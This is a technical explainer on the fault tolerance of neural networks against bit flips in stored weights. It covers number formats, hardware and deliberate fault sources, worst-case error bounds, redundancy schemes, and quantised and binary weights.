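# Fault-tolerant neural network architectures and the cost of optimising them against weight errors

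## What a bit flip does to a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers learned from examples. Computer memory stores these numbers as bits, and a bit flip is an unintended change of a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. A network is fault-tolerant if its output stays right, or nearly right, while some of its stored numbers are wrong. Part of this tolerance comes from the hardware. The rest depends on how many neurons share a task, how they connect, what kind of number represents each connection, and whether the network was trained with faults present. Engineers can search automatically for fault-tolerant structures, but the search takes a great deal of computation because it must score each candidate both with and without faults.

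Fault tolerance matters most where a wrong output can do physical harm or where nobody can repair the machine. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, name self-driving cars, satellites that process their own images, and the autonomous landing of space probes.

### From one weight to the output

A neural network is made of neurons, each of which performs a small calculation. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, a stored number that scales the signal passing from one neuron to another. It then adds the products and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, the ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, the value it passes on for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer works on the activations of the previous one, and the last layer produces the network's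 output, such as a score for each kind of object a picture might show.

Take a neuron with inputs 2, 1 and 4 and weights 0.34375, −0.25 and 0.125. Its total is

0.34375 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 4 = 0.9375,

and since this is positive, the activation is also 0.9375. Now let a fault raise the first weight to 0.359375. The weight is off by 0.015625, its input is 2, and the total therefore rises by 0.03125. In general an error in a weight shifts the total by that error times the input on the same connection. If the input happens to be zero, as it often is after a ReLU, the fault has no effect at all on this picture, though it may well have one on the next.

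The shifted activation then goes to the neurons of the next layer. If two of them receive it through weights of 0.5 and −2, their totals move by about 0.016 and −0.063, so one faulty weight has disturbed two neurons, one by less than the original shift and one by more. From layer to layer, such errors can grow, shrink, cancel or vanish, depending on the other weights and the input. Usually only the ranking of the output scores matters. In *FTT-NAS*, Ning, Ge and colleagues (2020) count a fault as an error only if it changes which class has the highest score. A picture that scores 4.1 for "cat" and 3.7 for "dog" is still classified as a cat until faults close the 0.4 gap.

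Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, attribute the natural tolerance of neural networks to activation functions and rankings that hide small deviations, and to pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values. But a single flipped bit can still change the output. Cano-Páez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, flipped a random bit in a random parameter, and found a five that the network now classified as a seven.

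The location of the fault also matters. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped 20 damaging bits in VGG16, an image classifier with ten classes. Accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, when all 20 were in the first layer, but was still 85% when all 20 were in the last. They explain that an early error has more layers in which to grow. They add that this may not hold for every architecture, since the most damaging bits were more evenly spread in networks with shortcuts between layers.

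### The stored format sets the size of the error

How much a bit flip changes a weight depends on what the bit represents. Many networks store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, 8 bits hold the exponent (a power of two) and 23 bits hold the mantissa, the digits that the power of two multiplies. *Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Makrani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 0.34375, which is 1.375 × 2^−2. Flipping one of the mantissa bits changes it to 0.359375, the small error followed above. Flipping the top exponent bit changes it to 1.375 × 2^126, a number with 39 digits.

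The second result occurs because the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so switching it on multiplies the weight by 2^128. This bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes most trained weights. The next bit down is normally 1 in such weights, and flipping it to 0 divides the weight by 2^64, which in effect deletes the connection. Flips that raise the exponent are therefore far more dangerous than flips that lower it.

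Other networks store each weight as a small integer, usually of 8 bits, times a step size common to the whole layer. This is quantisation. In the usual encoding, two's complement, the integer is

−128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + … + 2·b1 + b0,

where each b is a bit. A flip of bit j moves the weight by exactly 2^j steps. The lowest bit moves it by one step and the sign bit, b7, by 128 steps, which is half of the 256 available values. Nothing can move it further. With a step of 1/256, the weight 0.34375 is the integer 88, and a flipped sign bit turns 88 into −40. The table follows several flips of this weight through the neuron above.

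| Format | Bit flipped | Weight after the flip | Neuron's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| either | none | 0.34375 | 0.9375 |
| 32-bit float | one mantissa bit | 0.359375 | 0.96875 |
| 32-bit float | sign | −0.34375 | −0.4375 |
| 32-bit float | second exponent bit | about 2 × 10^−20 | 0.25 |
| 32-bit float | top exponent bit | 1.375 × 2^126 | about 2.3 × 10^38 |
| 8-bit integer | lowest bit | 0.34765625 | 0.9453125 |
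| 8-bit integer | bit 6 | 0.09375 | 0.4375 |
| 8-bit integer | sign | −0.15625 | −0.0625 |

The ReLU turns a negative total into an activation of zero, which limits the harm from both sign flips but not from the exponent flip. A total of 2.3 × 10^38 is close to the largest number the 32-bit format can hold, and one or two more multiplications can push it over the limit, after which the computer records infinity or "not a number". Nazari and colleagues report that a single flip that ruins a model often produces these values, which makes the failure easy to notice.

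Measurements support the arithmetic. Rakin and colleagues found that one flip of the top exponent bit in a randomly picked 32-bit weight was enough to break an image network. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) tested real flips in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), using 16-bit floating-point weights, where setting the top exponent bit multiplies a weight by 65,536. They tried each flip at 50 places in each of five image networks and recorded the worst outcome. Flips of the top exponent bit reduced average accuracy from 71% to below 0.1%, while mantissa flips lowered it by 0.02 of a percentage point. The choice of number format therefore changes the expected error per flip enormously, even if the network's structure stays the same.

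### Where faults come from

Memory can develop errors by itself. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes: radiation, manufacturing variation, unstable supply voltage, heat, ageing, and signals that arrive too late because the chip runs at too low a voltage or too high a speed. Some designers lower the voltage on purpose to save energy and rely on the network to tolerate the resulting errors.

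A soft error corrupts the stored bit but leaves the circuit intact, so writing the correct value again repairs it. A hard error is permanent. Hard errors are especially common in resistive memory, an experimental technology that stores a weight as the electrical resistance of a cell and does the multiplication inside the memory. Its typical defect is the stuck-at fault, in which a cell is permanently fixed at its lowest or highest value. Ning and colleagues cite one fabricated device in which more than 10% of the cells were stuck, 9.04% at one extreme and 1.75% at the other. In the scheme they study, each cell holds a whole weight, so a stuck cell fixes its weight at either zero or the largest magnitude the format allows.

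People can also cause faults on purpose, with voltage pulses, electromagnetic fields, lasers or Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by rapidly and repeatedly accessing their neighbours. A given flip has the same effect on the network whatever caused it, but it matters whether faults are random or targeted, meaning that an attacker places them where they do the most harm.

Flipping a few chosen bits does far more damage than flipping many random ones. Rakin and colleagues stored ResNet-18, a widely used image network, in 8-bit integers and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. Flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point. A year later, *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues,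 2020) restated the 13-bit result as the problem that a defence had to solve. The result is still a common point of reference, though by now a historical one.

The attack succeeded because of which weights it hit and how their errors combined. The size of the flips alone cannot explain the gap. One bit in eight is a sign bit, so 100 random flips include 12 or 13 sign bits on average, and each of these moves its weight as far as any flip can in this format. Yet the random flips barely affected the network. A network's larger size did not protect it either, since ResNet-50, with more than twice as many stored bits, needed 11 chosen flips. A result about random faults is therefore weak evidence about targeted ones.

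### A number of flips and a rate of flips

"One hundred flips" is a number. Engineers more often state a bit-error rate, the probability that any one stored bit is flipped. If a network has n weights of b bits each, and every bit flips independently with probability p, the expected number of flips is

n × b × p.

At a given bit-error rate, a larger network has more flips on average. Stored in 8-bit form, ResNet-18's 11.7 million weights take up 93,516,096 bits, and the 61.1 million weights of AlexNet, an older image network, take up 488,806,720. At a rate of one in a million, ResNet-18 averages about 94 flips and AlexNet about 489. An average of 100 flips corresponds to a rate of 1.07 in a million for ResNet-18 and 0.2 in a million for AlexNet.

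If each bit flips independently with probability p, the expected share of damaged weights is the same whatever the size of the network. A weight of b bits suffers at least one flip with probability 1 − (1 − p)^b, which is approximately b × p when p is small. For 8-bit weights and a flip rate of one in a million, about 0.0008% of the weights are damaged. A test that fixes the number of flips favours larger networks because the same number of errors affects a smaller share of their weights, while a test that fixes the flip rate removes this advantage. Two designs can therefore rank differently under the two tests, and a claim that one is more robust means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

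Size also matters when faults are very rare, because a larger network is more likely to contain at least one. At a rate of one flip per billion bits, ResNet-18 has about a 9% chance of containing any flip, and the larger AlexNet about 39%. This probability is the most relevant measure if a single flipped bit can ruin the output.

The bit-error rate a network can tolerate depends on its number format and task. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) cites work in which convolutional networks, the standard type for images, lost almost no accuracy at a bit-error rate of about one in ten thousand. That rate would mean about 9,350 flips in an 8-bit ResNet-18, but the cited work does not prove that ResNet-18 would remain accurate on ImageNet with that many.

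Published rates also do not all count the same thing. What a rate counts depends on the fault model, which is the assumed rule for which values go wrong, how often and by how much. Debnath and colleagues select each weight with a certain probability and corrupt exactly one of its bits. For 8-bit weights, a rate of one in ten thousand under their rule produces an eighth as many flips as the same rate applied to every bit.

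Most fault models also assume that faults occur independently. Ning and colleagues point to measurements on fast on-chip memory that fit this assumption, but field data from large machines look different. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined memory errors that GPUs could neither correct nor confine to the affected program, and traced over 90% of more than 38,000 such errors to a few GPUs, with most of the errors occurring during the testing phase. An average error rate can therefore be wrong for almost every machine an operator runs, because most have hardly any errors of this kind and a few defective ones have thousands.

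### Protection in hardware and in the network

The classical protection against faults is triplication, in which the designer builds the circuit three times and takes the majority output. This works for any single fault and requires no knowledge of the network, but it adds about 200% to the logic and raises power consumption accordingly. Ning and colleagues cite a small network for which engineers triplicated only the vulnerable layers, reducing the extra logic to 50%. But Cano-Páez and colleagues point out that someone must first find the critical layers by fault injection, which means corrupting values on purpose and measuring the effect, and must then repeat the process to check the protected design.

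Error-correcting codes protect memory with much less overhead than triplication. They store extra bits that make it possible to find and repair a limited number of flipped bits. On the GPU that Lin and colleagues tested, switching the code on took about 6.5% of the memory and up to 12% of the memory bandwidth, and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. It would have repaired every flip they saw, and the manufacturer, NVIDIA, recommended switching it on. But an ordinary code repairs only one flipped bit in each block of data and can make the errors worse when several bits in a block flip, and *GPUThor* (2026) extends Rowhammer to GPUs that have such codes. Small devices often lack error-correcting codes.

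Protection inside the network is therefore most useful where there are no error-correcting codes, where faults are too dense for the codes to correct, as in resistive memory with a tenth of its cells stuck, or where a designer wants to run the chip at a voltage that causes errors. Liu and colleagues argue that hardware protection alone becomes prohibitively expensive as networks grow, but they also argue that changes to the network cannot replace it, because nobody can anticipate every combination of faults while designing a model.

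One remedy within the network is fault-tolerant training, which injects faults while the network learns so that its weights settle at values that work despite them. It needs no extra hardware when the network runs. Cano-Páez and colleagues list the drawbacks: the network may lose accuracy when no faults are present, training uses more energy, and an organisation that already has a trained and validated network must train and validate it again.

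Another approach is redistribution, which spreads the work of a few weights or neurons across more of them. Nazari and colleagues found that the language and vision models they tested contained single points of failure, weights or bits whose corruption alone ruins the output, as well as many neurons that contributed almost nothing. These neurons can take over part of the work of the critical ones, so that corrupting any one critical weight does less damage.

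The third remedy is to change the network's structure, meaning the number of neurons, the type of layer or the pattern of connections. The structure determines which paths an error can take and how many other signals it is combined with. When Ning and colleagues subjected three well-known image networks to the same rates of stuck cells, the networks lost very different amounts of accuracy, and their order by accuracy loss did not match their order by size.

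## A worst-case bound on the output error

Engineers can compare network structures by injecting faults into each one, but they cannot test every combination of faults. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose any 50 of them over ten years. There are about 2 × 10^40 ways to lose them, and each would need a test on every possible input. A proof can replace these tests if it bounds the output error using only numbers that an engineer can read off the network.

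In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) proved a limit on how many neurons or connections can fail in each layer before the output error exceeds a chosen tolerance. The limit holds for every input, whichever parts fail, so it covers targeted faults as well as random ones.

### The quantities in the theorem

The network approximates a target function whose values lie between 0 and 1. Without faults, it differs from the target by up to ε'. The user accepts an error of up to ε, which leaves an error budget of ε − ε' for faults. If ε is 0.25 and ε' is 0.05, the budget is 0.2. For a classifier, the budget is half the gap between the two highest scores, because the top class stays the same as long as faults move each score by less than that.

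A network has such a budget only if it is more accurate than required. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that a network with the minimum number of neurons for a given ε cannot lose any of them and still achieve ε.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | number of hidden layers; the output counts as layer L + 1 |
| N_l | width of layer l, meaning its number of neurons |
| f_l | number of failed neurons in layer l, or of failed connections into it |
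| w_l | largest weight, ignoring its sign, on the connections into layer l |
| K | steepest slope of the activation function |
| C | cap on the value that a faulty neuron can transmit |

A neuron applies its activation function to its total. K is the largest factor by which that function can multiply the difference between two totals. It is 1 for the ReLU and 1/4 for the standard sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0 on one side and 1 on the other. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui use the sigmoid throughout.

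A failed neuron either crashes and sends 0 or sends an arbitrary wrong value. A sigmoid neuron normally sends a value between 0 and 1, so a crash changes its value by at most 1, and C is 1. For arbitrary values, the proof uses C as the limit on both the value sent and the error. This limit is slightly too small for the error, because a neuron that should send 1 and sends −C is wrong by C + 1. It is safer to define C as the largest possible gap between the value sent and the correct value.

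### One hidden layer

With a single hidden layer and crashed neurons, the condition is

f ≤ (ε − ε') / w,

where w is the largest weight between the hidden layer and the output. A crashed neuron removes its weight times its activation from the output, which is at most w × 1, so f crashed neurons remove at most f × w.

Ten hidden neurons with output weights of 0.1 can together contribute up to 1 to the output, as can a hundred with output weights of 0.01. Losing one neuron changes the output by at most 0.1 in the narrow network and 0.01 in the wide one. If the output error may not exceed 0.2, the narrow network tolerates two crashes and the wide one twenty.

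Both are 20% of the neurons, so in the worst case a wider network tolerates more failures but not a larger share of failed neurons.

### Amplification by later layers

In a deeper network, an error has to pass through every layer between the fault and the output. The theorem for failed neurons requires

C × Σ f_l × K^(L−l) × w_(L+1) × Π (N_j − f_j) × w_j < ε − ε'.

The sum runs over the hidden layers, l = 1 to L, and the product runs over the hidden layers after layer l, j = l + 1 to L.

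The formula bounds how much an error can grow as it passes through the network. If a neuron in layer l sends a value that is wrong by C, every neuron in the next layer receives that error multiplied by a weight of at most w_(l+1), and its activation function multiplies the error by at most K. Each neuron in the layer after that adds up the errors from all of these neurons, so each later hidden layer can multiply the error by K × N × w. The formula subtracts failed neurons from the width N because it counts their errors separately.

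Suppose a network has three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons each, no weight is larger than 0.1, and C is 1. Each layer that an error passes through can multiply it by up to 0.25 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5. One crashed neuron in the third hidden layer therefore changes the output by at most 0.1. The limit is 0.25 for a crash in the second layer and 0.625 for a crash in the first.

Smaller weights lower the limit because the product includes a weight at every layer. If the designer halves all the weights, the limit for a first-layer crash falls to an eighth, from 0.625 to 0.078, because the error passes through three sets of weights. The slope enters the product in the same way. With K = 1 and the same cap on transmitted values, the limit for a first-layer crash would be 10, sixteen times the limit with the sigmoid.

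El Mhamdi and colleagues checked the effect of the slope K on small random networks with four layers of four neurons, for which they could try every combination of crashes. With ReLUs, the error grew as the fourth power of K. With sigmoids, it levelled off, because a sigmoid near 0 or 1 hardly responds to further changes.

Both remedies have drawbacks. A network with smaller weights needs more neurons to reach the same total. A gentler activation function makes each neuron distinguish less sharply between inputs, and the network may take longer to learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues found that training stopped converging as K approached zero.

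Widening a hidden layer reduces the effect of losing a neuron only in that layer, so a designer has to widen every layer to protect the whole network. Suppose the designer duplicates every neuron in one hidden layer and halves the weights that leave it. The network's output stays the same, and losing one neuron in that layer has half the effect. But an error from an earlier layer now passes through twice as many neurons, each with half the outgoing weight, so the bound on the output error it causes does not change.

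### Failed connections

A flipped bit damages a weight rather than a neuron, so the theorem for failed connections is closer to the problem of bit flips. In a slightly corrected form, it requires

C × Σ f_l × w_l × K^(L+1−l) × Π N_j × w_j ≤ ε − ε'.

The sum runs from l = 1 to L + 1 because connections into the output can also fail. The product runs over every layer after layer l, including the output, whose width is 1. It uses N_j, which is safe, where El Mhamdi and Guerraoui print N_j − f_j. Their version cannot be right for connections, since a neuron keeps working when one of its inputs fails. A single failed connection into the output would make the last factor 1 − 1 = 0 and remove the contribution of every fault in earlier layers.

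The table applies both theorems to the network with three layers of 100 neurons.

| Location of the fault | One crashed neuron in this layer | One dead connection into this layer |
|---|---|---|
| first hidden layer | 0.625 | 0.015625 |
| second hidden layer | 0.25 | 0.00625 |
| third hidden layer | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| output | – | 0.1 |

The two columns are consistent, since a crashed neuron in the first layer disables its 100 connections into the second, and 100 × 0.00625 = 0.625. A dead connection into the output does the most damage because it removes a neuron's whole contribution, and no later layer weakens the error.

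The factor w_l in this theorem fits a connection that goes dead, which removes at most its weight times the activation. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also consider a connection that transmits an arbitrary signal of up to C, for which their own lemma implies a factor of 1 instead of w_l. A bit flip shifts the receiving neuron's total by the change in the weight times the activation, so the right factor is the largest change in weight that a flip can cause. For 8-bit integers, this change is at most 128 steps. If the designer chose the step size so that the largest weight is 127 steps, the factor is almost exactly w_l, so the theorem is a good guide to bit flips. It is a poor guide for floating-point weights, because flipping an exponent bit can change a weight by much more than w_l.

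### Width at a fixed fault rate

The comparison of ten neurons with a hundred held the number of failures fixed. In hardware, it is often more realistic to fix the failure rate, in which case the wider network loses more neurons. Suppose every hidden neuron sends 1 and fails independently with probability 10%.

| | 10 neurons, weights of 0.1 | 100 neurons, weights of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one lost neuron | 0.1 | 0.01 |
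| Neurons lost on average | 1 | 10 |
| Average fall in the output | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the fall | 0.095 | 0.03 |
| Chance of a fall above 0.2 | 7% | 0.08% |

The extra neurons make the error more predictable and large errors rare, but they do not reduce the average error. If n neurons each contribute 1/n and fail with probability p, the output falls by p on average, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). A network with a hundred times as many neurons therefore has a tenth of the spread. In this simple case the designer can cancel the average error in advance by multiplying the output by 1/(1 − p), but not the spread, because each damaged network deviates from the average by a different amount.

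El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, use this example as the best possible case. They contrast it with a network in which one neuron does all the computation and the other n − 1 are idle, which fails with probability p however many neurons it has. Width therefore helps only if the computation is spread across the neurons. The failures must also be independent. If neurons always fail ten at a time, the network with a hundred neurons has the same spread as the one with ten.

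The 2019 paper extends the result to deeper networks. The variance of the output error (the square of the standard deviation) still falls as 1/n if failures are rare, each layer has at least about a hundred neurons, and neighbouring neurons compute similar things. Ordinary training does not guarantee this similarity, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues added terms to the training objective that encourage it. They then measured the predicted decline in networks trained on handwritten digits. They also derived that a layer with too few neurons becomes a single point of failure for the whole network. Among three standard image networks compared at a failure rate of 1%, those with more parameters were more tolerant, but the comparison used only one image.

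### Where the bound is loose

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bound tight, meaning that no smaller bound would hold for all networks with the same widths, slopes and largest weights. The error in a particular network can be far below the bound. If one output weight is 0.1 and all the others are 0.01, losing five neurons changes the output by at most 0.14, but the formula gives 0.5 because it uses the largest weight for every neuron. The error in a deep network reaches the bound only if all the failed neurons send their highest values through the largest weights, the errors all have the same sign, and every activation function they pass through is at its steepest. A sigmoid is steepest at only one point, so with several layers the error is always at least slightly below the bound.

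The bound becomes looser quickly as depth increases. If the example network had 20 hidden layers instead of three, the bound for a first-layer crash would be 0.1 × 2.5^19, or about 3.6 million. But the network's output is a sum of 100 activations between 0 and 1 with weights of at most 0.1, so no fault in a hidden neuron can change it by more than 10. The bound is still correct, but it is useful for deep networks only if K × N × w is close to 1 or below it, which is rare in trained networks.

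Experiments confirm that worst cases are unrepresentative. In the random ReLU networks, El Mhamdi and colleagues found that the largest error over all inputs and all crashes was on average a hundred times the error from the worst crash on a typical input. To estimate the average error, they proposed replacing the largest weight in each layer with the average weight in the bound. In networks trained to read digits, the measured errors stayed below this estimate, and were furthest below it in those trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

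With several layers, however, the averaged formula only estimates the output error and doesn't guarantee an upper bound. Suppose that a neuron feeds two others through weights of 1 and 0, and these two feed the output through weights of 1 and 0. The average weight is 0.5 at both stages, so the formula predicts half of the error that actually reaches the output. Averaging therefore underestimates the effect of large weights that follow one another along a path, which are the most dangerous for a network.

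In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained small sigmoid networks with ten different dropout rates and tested whether various formulas ranked them correctly. Worst-case formulas, which multiply together the sizes of all the weight layers, ranked 25 to 32% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 50% for guessing. The team's new formula for the variance was wrong for 3.6% of the pairs, but the matching formula for the average error was wrong for 41%. A worst-case bound can certify a shallow network but is a poor way to choose between designs when faults are random.

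The cap C is a more serious limitation. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that without it, when a faulty neuron can transmit any value, no network tolerates even one such neuron. They justify the cap with biology, where a nerve connection can carry only a limited charge. Floating-point weights in computer memory have no comparable limit, because of their exponent bits.

A sigmoid partly restores the cap, because a sigmoid neuron sends at most 1 however large its total becomes. An engineer can therefore count the neuron that uses the corrupted weight as one faulty neuron with C = 1. This fails for weights that lead into the output, where no activation function follows, and for ReLU neurons, which pass on any positive total unchanged. It also fails if the calculation produces "not a number", which a sigmoid does not remove.

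### Reliable networks from unreliable parts

Using redundancy to compensate for faulty components is an older idea than most neural network research. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) studied circuits in which every logic gate sometimes gives the wrong answer. Taking a majority vote among three copies corrects an error in one of them, but in these circuits the gates that count the votes are also faulty.

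*Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes his solution. He replaced each wire with a bundle of three and each gate with several copies, followed by several voting circuits, so that no single voter decides the result. He then treated the assembly as a single gate and repeated the construction. After five rounds, each original wire has become 243 wires. If the original gates' failure probability is below a certain threshold, every round makes the assembly more reliable, and enough rounds make the error as small as the designer wants. Above the threshold, the voters introduce more errors than they remove. For formulas built from one common type of two-input gate, later researchers put the threshold at about 9%.

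According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, a later paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, von Neumann was unhappy with his result because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

In the early 1990s, researchers added redundancy to neural networks by replicating hidden neurons. Dhananjay Phatak and Israel Koren built fault-tolerant networks this way. Neti, Schneider and Young (1992) instead looked for weights that minimise the effect of losing any one neuron. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui knew of no other attempt to state the task as a formal optimisation problem, and their contribution was to cover many failures at once.

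Replication needs no voting circuit, because the next neuron adds up the copies. But a sum protects less well than a vote, because one copy with an enormous value ruins the sum, whereas the median of three copies ignores it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in 2019 by widening a network until it was usually right and then taking the median output of several copies. Their procedure required 20 copies of a digit-reading network with 500 hidden neurons to keep the added error below 0.009 with a failure probability of one in 100,000.

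Zlokapa and colleagues asked whether von Neumann's result also holds for neurons, including those that correct errors. They considered neurons whose inputs sometimes fail to arrive and whose outputs contain random noise. Von Neumann's scheme still works against lost signals, with a median in place of the majority vote. In one version, built from ReLUs that each send 0 with some probability, the threshold for that probability is about 3.7%.

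Noise is harder to remove. A majority vote among n copies makes a wrong yes-or-no answer exponentially rarer as n grows, but averaging n noisy values reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so making it a thousand times smaller takes a million copies. The same square root limits the benefit of width at a fixed fault rate.

They overcame this limit with a code modelled on grid cells, neurons that record an animal's location. The code represents a number by its remainders after division by several different numbers. For example, 17 leaves remainders of 2, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. If the network uses only a few of the possible combinations, a noisy remainder conflicts with the others, and a decoder can choose the number that best fits all the remainders. Zlokapa and colleagues also compute with the encoded values and correct errors after each step with neurons that are themselves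 noisy.

They prove that such a network can simulate any logical formula of N gates with an error probability of at most q, provided that the noise and the rate of lost signals are below fixed thresholds. The number of neurons required grows slowly, in proportion to N × log(N/q), but the constant of proportionality can be enormous. To make one simulated logic gate tolerate noise as strong as they estimate for real neurons, they combined ten divisors with 3,000 repetitions.

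The theorem therefore shows that reliable networks of unreliable neurons exist, but not that they are practical. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026), which studies whether language models can learn such protection in training, describes the construction as computing reliably, "although not necessarily efficiently". The construction also starts from a logical formula, so an engineer cannot simply apply it to a trained image network. Zlokapa and colleagues have a version for networks with ordinary, normally distributed weights, but it corrects the noise but not the lost signals.

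## Number formats and neuron types that limit the damage

The worst-case theorem applies only if the error that one fault can cause is capped. A designer can cap this error by choosing how the network stores numbers and what kind of calculation its neurons perform. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) compares these choices under random faults.

They calculated the expected squared error, which is the square of the change in a neuron's total, averaged over all possible patterns of bit flips. Squaring prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling and gives large errors more influence. They assumed that every stored bit flips independently with probability p, and warn that faults which strike several cells together can cause larger shared errors than their formulas predict.

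They conclude that low precision, bounded activations, sparse connections and few layers each make a network more fault-tolerant, and that networks built from lookup tables combine all four.

### The expected error of an integer weight

Take a weight stored as a b-bit integer with step s. A flip of bit k moves the weight by 2^k steps, so the squared change is s² × 4^k. If p is so small that two flips in the same weight are negligible, the expected squared change is

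p·s²·(1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(b−1)) = p·s²·(4^b − 1)/3.

The last step holds because multiplying the sum in brackets, S, by 4 shifts every term up by one place, so 4S − S = 4^b − 1.

For 8 bits, S is 21,845, of which the sign bit contributes 16,384, or three quarters. With a step of 1/256, the expected squared change of one weight is almost exactly p/3.

Each weight's error is multiplied by its input before it reaches the total. Because the errors are independent, the expected squared error of the total is the expected squared error of one weight times the sum of the squared inputs. For the example neuron with inputs 2, 1 and 4, the squares sum to 21, so the expected squared error is 21 × p/3 = 7p.

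The exact formula has a further term because flips also shift the weights systematically. On average, flips turn an integer w into (1 − 2p)w − p, which pulls every weight towards the middle of the range. This term is proportional to p², so it matters little when faults are rare.

### Fewer bits with the same step or the same range

Whether fewer bits are much safer, as the formula suggests, depends on what the designer holds constant. In the table, R is the range the integers cover, 2^b × s.

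| Bits per weight | Expected squared change, same step | Expected squared change, same range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21,845 × p·s² | 0.3333 × p·R² |
| 4 | 85 × p·s² | 0.3320 × p·R² |
| 2 | 5 × p·s² | 0.3125 × p·R² |
| 1 | 1 × p·s² | 0.25 × p·R² |

Going from 8 bits to 4 with the same step size reduces the expected squared change in a weight by a factor of 257. But 4-bit integers cover only a sixteenth of the range. With a step size of 1/256, for example, the weight 0.34375 needs the integer 88, which is out of range because the largest signed 4-bit integer is 7.

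A designer who quantises a trained network normally chooses the step so that the integers reach the largest weights. The range then stays the same and the step doubles with every bit removed. Putting s = R/2^b into the formula gives

p·R²·(1 − 4^−b)/3.

Going from 8 bits to 4 reduces the expected squared change in a weight from bit flips by only 0.4%, and going down to a single bit reduces it by 25%. The reductions are small because flips in the removed low bits did almost no harm, while a flipped sign bit still moves the weight by half the range.

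Lower precision therefore makes integer weights more tolerant only if the range shrinks with the number of bits. Bacellar and colleagues give the largest possible error as proportional to 2^b, which is true only if the step is fixed. Their experiments did not meet this condition because they fitted a scale to each layer, as integers without a fitted scale were not accurate enough on the test tasks.

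The damage from an error depends on the size of the correct weights as well as the format's range, because an error does less harm when the weights are large compared with it. In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) used an 8-bit format that runs from −2 to just under 2, although most trained weights are smaller than 0.5. They multiplied each layer's weights by a constant before storing them and divided by the same constant after reading them, which also divides the error from any bit flip. At a bit-error rate of one in ten thousand, ResNet-50 classified 14.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly when the largest stored weight in each layer was 1, and 68.8% when it was 1.97, with the same number of bits. Without faults it reached 72.3%.

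Training can have a similar effect. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020), networks trained with a cap on the size of their weights had weights that used more of the available range than those of ordinary networks, and random bit flips at a rate of 1% caused a smaller relative error.

### Binary weights

A binary network is the extreme case, with only two possible weights, −1 and +1, each stored as one bit. A flip always changes the weight by 2, so the expected squared change is 4p. An 8-bit weight that covers the same range from −1 to 1 has an expected squared change of 1.33p, a third as much.

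Yet binary networks usually tolerate flips better. Every binary weight has size 1, while most weights in an 8-bit network are far smaller than the largest. If their typical size (root mean square) is a quarter of the maximum, the expected squared change is 21p times the average squared weight, compared with 4p for the binary network.

Binary weights also leave an attacker with less choice. In an 8-bit network, the attacker can turn a small weight into one of the largest in its layer, but in a binary network every flip has the same size. He et al. tested this defence in 2020 with binarisation-aware training, which restricts weights to two values while the network learns. They also tested a milder version, piecewise clustering, which keeps the 8-bit format but adds a training penalty that draws the weights towards two values. To bring accuracy below 11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures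 in ten classes, the attack needed 19.3 times as many flips as in the undefended network for ResNet-20, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11. These results differ too much for either to serve as a general measure of the protection.

Binary weights reduce accuracy because the network can no longer make some connections slightly stronger than others. Bacellar and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy without faults on a spoken keyword recognition task. A designer can compensate by adding neurons, but they use up some of the memory that binary weights save.

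### Floating-point weights and shared numbers

Integers keep their advantage over floating-point numbers whether the step or the range is fixed. Flipping the top exponent bit of a typical 32-bit floating-point weight multiplies its square by 2^256, or about 10^77, so the expected squared change is about 10^77 × p × w², and all the other bits together are negligible. In the 16-bit format, the factor is about 4 × 10^9. Bacellar and colleagues count only flips that leave a finite number, since infinity would make the average infinite.

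Averages this large are a poor guide to accuracy, because once an error is large enough to ruin the output, making it larger does no more harm. In the experiments, 32-bit and 16-bit networks both fell to the level of random guessing at a bit-error rate of about one in 100,000, even though their expected squared errors differ by 67 orders of magnitude. Both have the same number of dangerous bits, one top exponent bit for each stored number. The standard test network for handwritten digits had 256 hidden neurons and about 203,500 stored numbers, so at that rate about two of these bits flip on average.

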